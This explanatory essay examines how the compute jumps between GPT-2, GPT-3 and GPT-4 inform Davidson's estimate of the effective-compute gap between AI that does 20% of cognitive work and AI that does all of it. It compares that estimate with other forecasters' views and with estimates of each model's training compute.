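# What the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggest about the compute needed to go from partial to full task automation

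## Training compute, effective compute and the gap between partial and full automation

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI announced them in 2019, 2020 and 2023. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly a hundred times more computation to train than the model before, and each could do much more. Forecasters have since used these models as evidence when estimating how much more computation it takes to train AI that can do all of the world's paid mental work than AI that can do a modest share of it. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, studied this question in the most detail. His 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates that it takes about ten thousand times more, with very wide uncertainty, and bases this in part on how much better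 GPT-3 was than GPT-2.

### The three models

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write coherently for a page or more, though getting a good passage usually took a few tries. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It sometimes made physical errors, such as describing fires burning under water. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way without being trained for those tasks, but it fell well short of specialised systems.

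GPT-3 was built in much the same way as GPT-2, but at a larger size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a model with 175 billion parameters and tested whether it could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without being retrained. For instance, a user might supply a few dozen English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, and the model would continue the pattern. On some tests, GPT-3 matched systems that other researchers had tuned on thousands of examples, but on others, including some tests of reading comprehension, it still did badly. Learning from the prompt was also useful in practice because, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, the need to collect a large dataset for every new task had limited what language models could be used for.

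GPT-4 accepts images as well as text. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI pretrained it on the same kind of prediction task as earlier GPT models, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to guide further training. OpenAI reported human-level results on various professional and academic exams but said the model was less capable than humans in many real-world situations. It did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so every compute figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate.

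### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The largest training run Davidson knew of in mid-2022 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the totals are so large, forecasters compare runs in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is 2 OOMs and a threefold increase is about half an OOM. When factors multiply, their OOMs add, so a developer who spends ten times as much on chips that do ten times as many operations per dollar increases training compute by 1 + 1 = 2 OOMs.

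Better algorithms can reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, which a raw count of operations doesn't capture. Davidson therefore defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by "software", meaning the efficiency of today's algorithms relative to those of 2020. The unit is the 2020-FLOP, so a training run's size is the number of operations that a developer with only 2020 algorithms would have needed to reach the same abilities.

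Suppose one laboratory trains a model in 2020 with 10²⁴ FLOP, and another trains one in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms that are ten times as efficient. The later run is equivalent to 10²⁶ 2020-FLOP, so effective compute has risen by 2 OOMs, one from the extra operations and one from the better algorithms. The tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025 is Davidson's illustration, not a measurement. This definition of effective compute is common. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, also multiplies training compute by a "compute efficiency gain".

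Davidson's estimate of the 2020-FLOP needed for full automation assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train AI to do every cognitive task with the ideas of 2020, provided experts had two to five years to experiment and design the training run. Anyone who thinks full automation requires an insight that no amount of 2020-style training could replace will reject this assumption and the calculations that depend on it.

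Treating software as a single multiplier is also a problem, because the gain from a new algorithm can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), where training with the new algorithm on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old one on C. For some innovations f(C) changes with C, so an exchange rate of ten 2020-FLOP per FLOP may hold for a run of one size and fail for a run a thousand times larger. The gap Davidson wants to measure spans several orders of magnitude, so the exchange rate could change considerably across it.

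Estimates of how fast software improves also vary. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, cites the standard finding that the pretraining compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which includes post-training, gives a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year in the compute needed to match a level of ability that earlier models had reached. Davidson deliberately chose a cautious figure, a doubling every two and a half years, or about 1.3-fold a year. Effective compute is still useful for bookkeeping, but a total in 2020-FLOP is much less certain than a total in plain FLOP.

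### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson's central quantity is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20% of them. In his best-guess scenario, training requires 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP for all tasks and 10³² for 20% of them, so the gap is a factor of 10⁴, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Because the gap is a ratio, someone could accept it and still think both compute estimates are far too high.

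Davidson uses "cognitive task" to mean any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks, for example, include looking at a leak, choosing a repair and deciding from one second to the next what to do with each hand, but not the physical labour.

The tasks do not count equally. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind Davidson's summary, weights each one by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

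$$\text{weight of task } T = \frac{\text{total pay for time spent on } T}{\text{total pay for all tasks}}$$

An accountant who earns $40 an hour and spends ten hours a week reconciling ledgers adds $400 a week to the total pay for that task. So "20% of tasks" means tasks that earned people 20% of the pay counted this way, which could be few or many distinct activities. Davidson intends the tasks to be the smallest subtasks of a job, so that he can treat each as something AI either can or cannot do.

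"Readily perform" adds two conditions. It must be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that the AI can do the task, and they must be able to finish those changes within a year if they make them a priority. Suppose an AI can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a special format that nobody in the firm produces. If the firm would need three years to change that, the AI cannot readily perform the task. The definition therefore concerns usefulness in a workplace as much as ability on a test, which matters a great deal when the evidence is test scores.

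Davidson starts at 20%, a choice he calls fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, which would be weak evidence of its general ability. By 50%, it might already be transforming the economy, and much of the period he wants to study would be over. He roughly equates 20% with $10 trillion a year, which is a fifth of the half of world output (about $100 trillion a year) that goes to labour. In 2023 he put AI below 1%, since even 1% would mean adding around $500 billion a year.

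The measure has weaknesses, several of which Davidson lists himself. It would be hard to tell in practice what percentage AI had reached. New tasks also keep appearing, and they have no weight because nobody was paid to do them in 2020.

In the notes to the version on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can perform 100% of tasks as soon as developers can run a single copy of a system, or set of systems, able to do them. It can automate those tasks only when the world has enough computers to run copies in place of every person now doing them. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. The gap is defined in terms of performing tasks, while Davidson's headline forecasts, in years, are for automating them. In his model, the distinction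 usually shifts the forecast by less than a year, because by the time anyone can afford such a large training run, there is ample hardware to run the trained system.

Davidson illustrates the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In a 1998 essay in a journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared the improvement of computers to "water slowly flooding the landscape". In Davidson's version, the area of each patch is proportional to the pay attached to it in 2020, and the water level is effective compute. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

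The size of the gap depends on how much the compute needed for automation varies across tasks. If most tasks need similar amounts, a small further increase would automate nearly all of them. If a few tasks need far more than the rest, the gap is wide even if 95% of tasks are automated early, because full automation includes the hardest task. The GPT models provide a known increase in compute and some evidence of which tasks it made automatable. Using a single measure of progress for all tasks is a simplification, since developers can collect data or design training for one kind of task and neglect another. Davidson's framework has no separate term for data.

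### Why the width matters

Davidson wants the gap in order to estimate how many years the world would have between partial and full automation. The basic calculation is a division:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{gap in OOMs}}{\text{growth of effective compute in OOMs per year}}$$

In Davidson's simplest version, people invest more in AI but AI does not yet help with the research. Effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year at first, while developers devote a rising fraction of the world's AI chips to that run. Growth slows to about 0.4 OOMs a year once that fraction can't rise further. The average is roughly 0.5, so a gap of 4 OOMs takes about 8 years. At the same rate, 1 OOM takes 2 years and 8 OOMs take 16, and Davidson considers that whole range plausible.

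His Full Takeoff Model adds a feedback loop that the division leaves out. As AI can do more tasks, it takes over parts of the research on chips and algorithms. If it does half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. Faster research raises effective compute, which raises the share of tasks AI can do. For a 4 OOM gap, modelling human investment more carefully lengthens the estimate from eight years to about twelve, and including AI's contribution then shortens it to about five.

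The commonly quoted figure of about three years is the median of 10,000 simulations with varying inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the group coded the model and ran the simulations. The median fell from five years to three partly because the gap was narrower. Davidson redrew any combination of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, and this lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. The rest of the fall comes from allowing that AI research may be easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of simulations range from under a year to more than twelve, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the project's website gives a median of 3.6 years, so three years is only a rough estimate.

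Effective compute has since grown faster than the simple calculation assumed. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year before counting better algorithms. Adding the standard threefold annual gain from software brings the total to about 1.2 OOMs a year. At that pace, 4 OOMs would take under three and a half years, even without further acceleration from AI's help in research. Spending cannot keep multiplying at this rate indefinitely, so the calculation overstates long-run growth.

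Nobody tracks the gap itself in a comparable way. Davidson's estimate of 4 OOMs, with a plausible range of 1 to 8, is a judgement based partly on the GPT comparison, which suggests about 5. He lowers his estimate because of comparisons of brain size among humans and animals and the practical obstacles to automating only part of a job, and raises it because some tasks may need training on problems that last months instead of seconds.

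## The argument from counting further jumps

Davidson derived his figure of about 5 OOMs from the GPT models. He looked at how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, guessed how many more improvements of that size separate partial from full automation, and multiplied by the compute one improvement had required. Other forecasters have used much the same method and reached different totals, partly because they start and finish their counts at different levels of ability.

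### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Moving from one model generation to the next took J OOMs of effective compute.
2. The newer model was better by an amount that people can recognise and use as a unit.
3. AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks is n of those units short of AI that can readily perform all of them.
4. Each further unit of improvement will also cost about J OOMs.

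If all four are true, then

$$\text{gap in OOMs} = n \times J$$

Because J is in OOMs, compute grows much faster than n. If one jump takes 300 times as much compute, two jumps take 300 × 300, or 90,000 times as much. Equal improvements are supposed to require multiplying compute by the same factor, rather than adding the same number of operations. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP more than GPT-2, but adding that amount again would only have doubled GPT-3's total, and nobody would expect a doubling to produce GPT-4.

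Researchers can estimate J from what they know about how developers trained each model, but they have no comparable way to estimate n. When Davidson wrote, neither AI that does a fifth of the work nor AI that does all of it existed, so he had to imagine both and compare the gap between them with one he had seen.

The size of the gap depends heavily on n, the number of further jumps. With J at 2.5, one further jump makes the gap 2.5 OOMs, two make it 5 and three make it 7.5. These values span most of the 1 to 8 OOM range that Davidson considers plausible. At the average pace in his simplest calculation, half an OOM a year, each extra jump adds five years.

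### Davidson's count from GPT-2 to GPT-3

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2. In the data he used, training compute increased about a hundredfold, and he assumed that better algorithms contributed another factor of three, for a total factor of about 300, or just under 2.5 OOMs.

Davidson had used both models and thought the difference "pretty big". His "extremely rough sense" was that AI able to readily perform 20% of language-based tasks would need about two more improvements of that size to readily perform all of them. Two times 2.5 is 5. The shorter version on Open Philanthropy's website has the same numbers but applies them to cognitive tasks in general, which is a stronger claim.

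Davidson then lowered the 5 to about 4, in effect setting J at 2 instead of 2.5. In 2022 DeepMind had published the Chinchilla scaling law, which showed that developers could get more from the same compute by training smaller models on more text. Davidson reasoned that, with this knowledge, developers could have gone from GPT-2 to GPT-3 with a smaller increase in compute. He also thought that better prompting and fine-tuning might further increase the gain from each OOM.

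This step risks counting the same progress twice. Later algorithmic improvements already count as growth in effective compute, which shortens the time needed to cross the gap. If Chinchilla also narrows the gap, it shortens the forecast a second time. One defence is that Davidson allows experts in 2020 two to five years of experiments. DeepMind published Chinchilla within that time, so those experts might well have found the same result. This defence is weaker for the even better scaling laws that he expected developers to have by the time AI could do 20% of tasks.

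Davidson made a similar calculation for the board game Go, using player ratings instead of impressions. On the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player beats another, about 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo by 300 to 700 points. Crossing the human range therefore takes four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. Starting just below professional level, where people begin to earn money from playing, cuts the distance by more than half.

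He put more weight on the Go figure than on the GPT one, because the comparison with people is firmer for Go. But Go is one game, and an AI system that improves quickly at one kind of work may improve slowly at another. To allow for this, he raised his estimate from the GPT and Go evidence back up, to a soft lower bound of 4 OOMs and a "very tentative" best guess of about 5.

### How much the count contributes to the overall estimate

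Davidson gives this evidence a weight of 3 out of 5. He gives 4 to differences in how much compute different kinds of task require, which suggest a gap of about 5 OOMs, and 3 to the relation between brain size and intelligence in people, which suggests 2 to 3. He gives 2 to comparisons between animals, which suggest about 3, and 2 to the possibility that some tasks need training on much longer problems, which suggests more than 5. He gives 4 to the practical difficulty of automating only part of a job, which reduces the gap by an amount he does not specify. He settles on 4 OOMs based on all this evidence.

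Davidson doesn't say he combined these with a formula, but a weighted average shows roughly how much the result depends on the GPT models. The average is 4.2 if we include only the considerations with numbers and treat "more than 5" as 5. Leaving out the GPT and Go evidence lowers it to 4.0. If Davidson had thought one more jump would be enough and used 2.5 instead of 5, the average would be 3.6. With three jumps, it would be 4.7.

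The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 supports the estimate of 4 OOMs but doesn't determine it. Changing n to 1 or 3 would move the total by about half an OOM. The evidence is also less varied than the list suggests, because Davidson's figure for differences between tasks relies partly on extrapolated GPT test scores.

### Davidson's view after GPT-4

Davidson made these estimates before GPT-4 came out. In May 2023, two months after its release, he discussed them on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His median estimate for the gap was then about 3,000 times as much effective compute, or 3.5 OOMs. He thought ten times as much might be enough and a million times as much was hard to rule out.

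He had also come to think that 10³⁶ FLOP, his median for full automation with 2020 algorithms, was too high, mainly because of GPT-4 and a pace of improvement he had not predicted. A lower total tends to mean a narrower gap, because less room remains between existing systems and full automation. His best guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* had been a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs if full automation took only 10³⁰ FLOP, and 5 to 6 OOMs if it took 10³⁸ or more.

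GPT-4 led him to change his forecast, but he did not give a new count of jumps. He did not say how the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 compared with the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or whether he still thought two more jumps would be enough.

Davidson did offer a count in a different unit, the difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so a tenfold increase in brain size is like going from chimpanzee to human and then making the same jump again. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this "could easily be enough" to go from 20% of tasks to all of them. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model with ten times as many parameters takes about a hundred times as much training compute, so the two jumps together take 2 OOMs. He counts two jumps with either unit, but the compute gap is 5 OOMs when the unit is a GPT generation and 2 OOMs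 when it is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Both units are large and familiar, and "about two more" is a natural guess for either.

### Counts with other starting points

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, treats the whole improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as a single jump. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, estimated that this jump took 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute. He expected developers to add another 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and to get a second jump of the same size. He thought this could well produce AI able to do basically any job that people can do remotely.

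In the formula, n is 1 and J is about 5. The product matches Davidson's 5, but the two totals measure different distances. Davidson starts from AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks, while Aschenbrenner starts from GPT-4, which could do less. If AI reaches the 20% mark 2 OOMs above GPT-4, for example, Aschenbrenner's forecast leaves only 3 OOMs for the gap as Davidson defines it.

Aschenbrenner also works in the opposite order from Davidson, who estimates how much improvement full automation requires and converts that into compute. Aschenbrenner forecasts the compute first and then asks where that much improvement would lead. He therefore needs to show only that one more jump is enough for full automation, not that it is exactly the amount required. This makes his claim easier to defend if little improvement is required, but it doesn't give him an estimate of how much is.

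The two also count different things in their OOMs. Davidson counts every algorithmic improvement as effective compute, while Aschenbrenner leaves out what he calls "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and access to tools. Aschenbrenner cites an Epoch AI survey that found unhobbling techniques were typically worth 5 to 30 times as much compute on many benchmarks, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. Adding that to his figures makes the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 about 5 to 7.5 OOMs in Davidson's terms.

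Even this conversion depends on the test. Aschenbrenner also cites OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, in which people liked the answers of a small model trained on human feedback as much as those of a model over a hundred times larger without that training. The training was worth 2 OOMs when judged by people's preferences, as much as a GPT generation. He suggests that letting a model think for months instead of minutes might be worth about 3 OOMs of pretraining, which he compares to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

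It is therefore often unclear what quantity the orders of magnitude (OOMs) measure. Anyone with the training records can count FLOP, but the size of an efficiency gain depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison, and the size of a gain from unhobbling varies widely with the test. Adding the three gives a total that looks more exact than its parts. The claim that 5 OOMs will bring another improvement of the same size also requires a scale of ability, which an axis marked in OOMs doesn't provide.

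Whether a jump includes better algorithms can change the count even between people who agree about everything else. Suppose two forecasters both think that full automation takes 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, about 7 OOMs more than GPT-4. One counts only physical compute, puts the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 2 OOMs, and concludes that 3.5 more jumps are needed. The other includes better algorithms, puts the same jump at 3 OOMs, and gets 2.3. If both had instead started with a hunch that two more jumps would be enough, the first would estimate that full automation takes 4 OOMs more compute than GPT-4, and the second would estimate 6.

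Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, predicted that another hundredfold scale-up would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). A hundredfold increase is roughly one GPT generation in physical compute. Taken alone, the prediction is compatible with Davidson's count, since he thought one more jump would not be enough but two would.

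Sutskever's broader view is harder to reconcile with counting further jumps. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the period from 2026 as another age of research. If progress now depends mainly on new ideas, a second or third hundredfold increase in compute might add little, and the compute used for earlier improvements would be a poor guide to how much later ones need.

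Ege Erdil, a researcher who worked at Epoch AI, doubts that improvement comes in interchangeable units. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes his disagreement with Matthew Barnett, who thought the next major ability could be agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps. Erdil replied that past breakthroughs came while compute grew by 9 orders of magnitude in a decade, a pace developers may not be able to sustain. He added that the next increase might improve something else, such as the handling of long documents, without improving agency.

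On this view, n is the number of important abilities still missing, and J is the average compute each one takes. If the 9 OOMs brought three major abilities, for example, each took an average of 3 OOMs. Two missing abilities would then require 6 OOMs, and four would require 12. The total depends on how finely one divides up abilities, and there is no agreed rule for doing so. But the view explains how a model could improve enormously and still be unable to do most jobs, if those jobs all depend on an ability it lacks.

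The table below compares the estimates. The last column gives each author's total, and only Davidson's figures are estimates of the gap from 20% to 100%.

| Estimate | Unit of improvement | Start and end | Further units | Total in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT comparison in the *Takeoff speeds report* | GPT-2 to GPT-3, 2.5 OOMs | 20% to 100% of language-based tasks | about 2 | 5, cut to 4 |
| Davidson, all evidence | none | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | no count | 4 (1 to 8) |
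| Davidson on 80,000 Hours | none for the median | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | no count | 3.5 (1 to 6) |
| Aschenbrenner in Situational Awareness | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 4.5 to 6 OOMs | GPT-4 to AI that can do remote jobs | about 1 | 5 (3 to 6), plus unhobbling |
| Sutskever in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* | a hundredfold scale-up, 2 OOMs | models of late 2025 to transformed abilities | more than 1 | more than 2, if scaling is enough |
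| Erdil in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* | one major new ability | models at the time to economic transformation | no count | no estimate |

Davidson supplied three of the rows, and Aschenbrenner's total covers a longer stretch of progress than Davidson's, so the similar totals of 3.5 to 5 are not independent measurements of one quantity.

### Comparing models with schoolchildren

Forecasters who count jumps need some idea of how big a jump is. Aschenbrenner describes GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high school student. He chose these labels by asking at what age the same abilities would have been impressive in a person. GPT-2 sometimes produced a coherent paragraph but could barely count to five. GPT-3 wrote simple poems, marketing copy and basic code, and GPT-4 could debug programs and beat most high school students on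 standard exams. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison "highly imperfect" and notes that GPT-4 was far better than a student at some tasks and unable to do others.

The labels make a large improvement easy to picture but give no measure of what another improvement of the same size would be. About 13 years separate a four-year-old from a seventeen-year-old, and 13 more lead to a thirty-year-old professional, which fits Aschenbrenner's conclusion that the next jump would produce something like an expert colleague. But people spend those later years specialising. One becomes a nurse and another a structural engineer, and neither could do the other's job. Full automation requires the skills of every occupation, so even if the analogy held perfectly, the AI could still fall well short of it.

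The comparison from child to expert also covers a much narrower set of abilities at the lower end than at the upper end. GPT-2 resembled a preschooler only in a few text tasks. A preschooler can also learn to use an unfamiliar tool, play a new game and get on with other children, and GPT-2 could do none of these things. At the upper end, Aschenbrenner's expert colleague does nearly everything an employee does, including learning a company's methods and managing projects for weeks.

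Aschenbrenner answers that GPT-4 mostly had the raw intelligence and that its failures came from how people had set it up. He has some evidence for this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of multi-step tasks as a bare pretrained model and 20% with the post-training it had at release. Better post-training, tools and supporting software later raised this to nearly 40% with the same underlying model. But forecasters need some way to tell when a model lacks an ability rather than the right setup. If they can attribute any failure to the setup, no result could count against the high school label.

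### Whether people can see how big a jump was

Davidson doesn't use school ages, but his judgement that the jump to GPT-3 was "pretty big" also rests on impression. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he worries that people may be worse at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. An adult might see less difference between two mice than between two colleagues, even if the mice differed more.

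If he is right, GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 by more than it seemed to. A larger unit means fewer units are left, so n should be lower than 2 and the gap narrower. The same bias would make later jumps look more impressive than earlier ones of equal size, as models came closer to human ability and people became better at telling them apart.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 seemed smarter than most people he discussed such things with. Partly because of this impression, he thought it might be able to automate 10% of cognitive tasks immediately or within a year, if firms made the effort. But he doubted that he could hand over even a fifth of his own work, because its parts were too closely connected.

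*larger language models may disappoint you*, by the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021), makes the opposite case, that people had overestimated the jump. It argues that GPT-3 was not clearly smarter than GPT-2 in the sense that mattered. Nostalgebraist accepted that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text, and that a perfect predictor would need a large part of human ability, but thought it was still unknown how many OOMs of scaling a noticeable gain in intelligence takes. Scaling matters a great deal if the answer is 1 OOM, but hardly at all if it is 100. Enthusiasts believed the number was small because they thought GPT-3 had already shown it.

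Part of the objection is that a prompt tests two abilities at once, working out which task the user wants and doing it. Larger models are better at both, but observers tend to credit the whole improvement to doing the task. nost cites experiments on French translation by another pseudonymous writer, janus. When GPT-3 got no examples, it often failed by printing a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. Examples seemed to help mainly by showing a model already competent at translation that the user wanted one.

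Comparison with smaller models raised the same doubt. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, prompted GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, an earlier model about 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either prompting hid much of what GPT-3 could do, or being 500 times larger helped very little. The blogger thought nobody knew which, and that testers should train both models on a task before comparing them.

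The essay also draws on long experience of reading the models' output. nostalgebraist ran a bot on Tumblr and moved it through successively larger models, from 774 million parameters to 6.1 billion. The improvement at each step was almost imperceptible, and over the whole range the bot seemed only a little smarter. The blogger couldn't name anything new that it could do. Larger models wrote for longer before producing nonsense, but the nonsense was just as bad. In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing.

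According to nostalgebraist's notes for an unwritten part of the essay, people are amazed by whichever GPT model they meet first and attribute this to its size. Someone who began with GPT-3 would credit it with much that GPT-2 could already do. This would make the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 look bigger than it was, so n should be higher than 2 and the gap wider. This bias is the opposite of the one Davidson worries about, and without a measure of ability nobody can say which is stronger.

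The essay quotes an attempt by the writer Gwern to quantify the improvement. To find one good poem, Gwern had to read 50 to 100 samples from the largest GPT-2 but about five from GPT-3, which made GPT-3 10 to 20 times better by this measure. nost replied that such a ratio shows how often a model fails but not why. A student might get half the questions right because she has learned half the course, or because she knows all of it but makes random mistakes.

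In November 2021, four months after writing the draft essay, nostalgebraist published it with notes withdrawing several of its claims. The draft had said that models almost never gain an ability suddenly as they grow, but in early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, performance on some tasks rose abruptly at around 100 billion parameters. The blogger had also overlooked a published method for testing GPT models in the way the essay recommended. That method made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size.

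The central forecast also did badly. The essay predicted that larger language models would not be smart in any way GPT-2 was not, and would stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a set of high school competition questions. By 2024, as Aschenbrenner reports, they solved over 90%. Larger training runs were only part of the reason. Developers had also taught models to reason step by step, so the result doesn't show what scale alone would have done. Even so, the essay's forecast was far too low for GPT-4.

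The warnings about evidence have proved more accurate. People still can't tell from an impression whether a model has learned to do a task or only to recognise a request for it, and they still judge a new model against the first one that impressed them.

For automation, however, it may not matter whether a larger model is smarter or only fails less often. As Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a driving system that is right 99% of the time is worthless, while one that is right 99.9999% of the time might replace a driver. The second makes one ten-thousandth as many mistakes, though a passenger on a short trip might not notice the difference. nostalgebraist expected larger models to automate the routine language work that GPT-3 could almost do, without any new kind of intelligence. Since Davidson weights tasks by pay, greater reliability alone could raise the share that AI can readily perform.

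## How much compute separated GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

Measured in raw FLOP, training compute grew roughly 80-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so each jump was a little under 2 OOMs. These are the values of J if only operations are counted. OpenAI also changed how it trained its models, especially between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and including those changes could nearly double the second jump. The raw figures are uncertain too, because OpenAI published enough detail to work out the compute for only one of the three models.

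### GPT-3's total

For a network like GPT-3, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed during training. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Two of them come from processing the token, when the network multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 per parameter.

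GPT-3's training compute is the most reliable figure in this comparison. Brown and colleagues calculate it in an appendix. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. They left out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which they estimate at under 10% of the total for models of this kind.

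Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes another way to estimate training compute when a developer doesn't publish the size of the model or the amount of text. The method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. That fraction is typically 30% to 50% for large training runs, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

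### Why estimates for GPT-2 differ

OpenAI published GPT-2's size but not how much text it processed in training. The dataset was 40 gigabytes, or about 10 billion tokens at the usual four bytes each, but developers in 2019 commonly trained on the same text many times. Each pass over the dataset took 6 × 1.5 billion parameters × 10 billion tokens, or 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Researchers have guessed both 20 and 100 passes, which would put the total between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

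Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, estimates about 42 passes over the training collection but calls the numbers shaky. *Pretraining a 124 M Parameter GPT 2 Language Model* puts OpenAI's training at 800,000 steps. At GPT-2's published batch size of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, that is 420 billion tokens, which is also 42 times the collection. The step count is for the smallest version of GPT-2, and the largest may have had a different schedule. If the schedule was the same, training the largest version took 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the 4 × 10²¹ that Situational Awareness attributes to Epoch AI, and compute grew 83-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

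The hardware method gives a less clear answer. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour each. Each chip can do about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 32 chips would have done only about 10²¹ FLOP in a week, making the jump to GPT-3 over 300-fold. But $8 an hour was Google's list price for a board of four chips. If OpenAI used 32 boards, the total rises to nearly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and the two methods agree. Karpathy's hardware figures come from an old Reddit thread and a model card, so they don't settle which total is right.

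These uncertainties partly explain why people describe the first jump as 100-fold, 250-fold or 300-fold. The 100-fold figure is the rounded increase in physical compute, and is close to the 117-fold increase in parameters. The 250-fold figure, which circulates in online discussions, would mean that GPT-2 took only 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 14 passes over its text. Davidson's 300-fold figure includes a threefold allowance for better algorithms as well as the increase in physical compute.

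If the estimate of 42 passes over GPT-2's training data is right, the whole increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from making the network bigger. GPT-3 was trained on fewer tokens than GPT-2, 300 billion against 420 billion, but with far less repetition. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl made up 60% of its training mix, and training covered less than half of that collection. Training made only 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, the most repeated source.

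### GPT-4's total

Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. According to a note beside the entry, this is a rough estimate made with much less information than was available for most other models.

Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4 on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. The table lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each of which does about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at its peak. At 30% to 50% of that speed, the chips would need 62 to 104 days to do 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a plausible length for a large training run.

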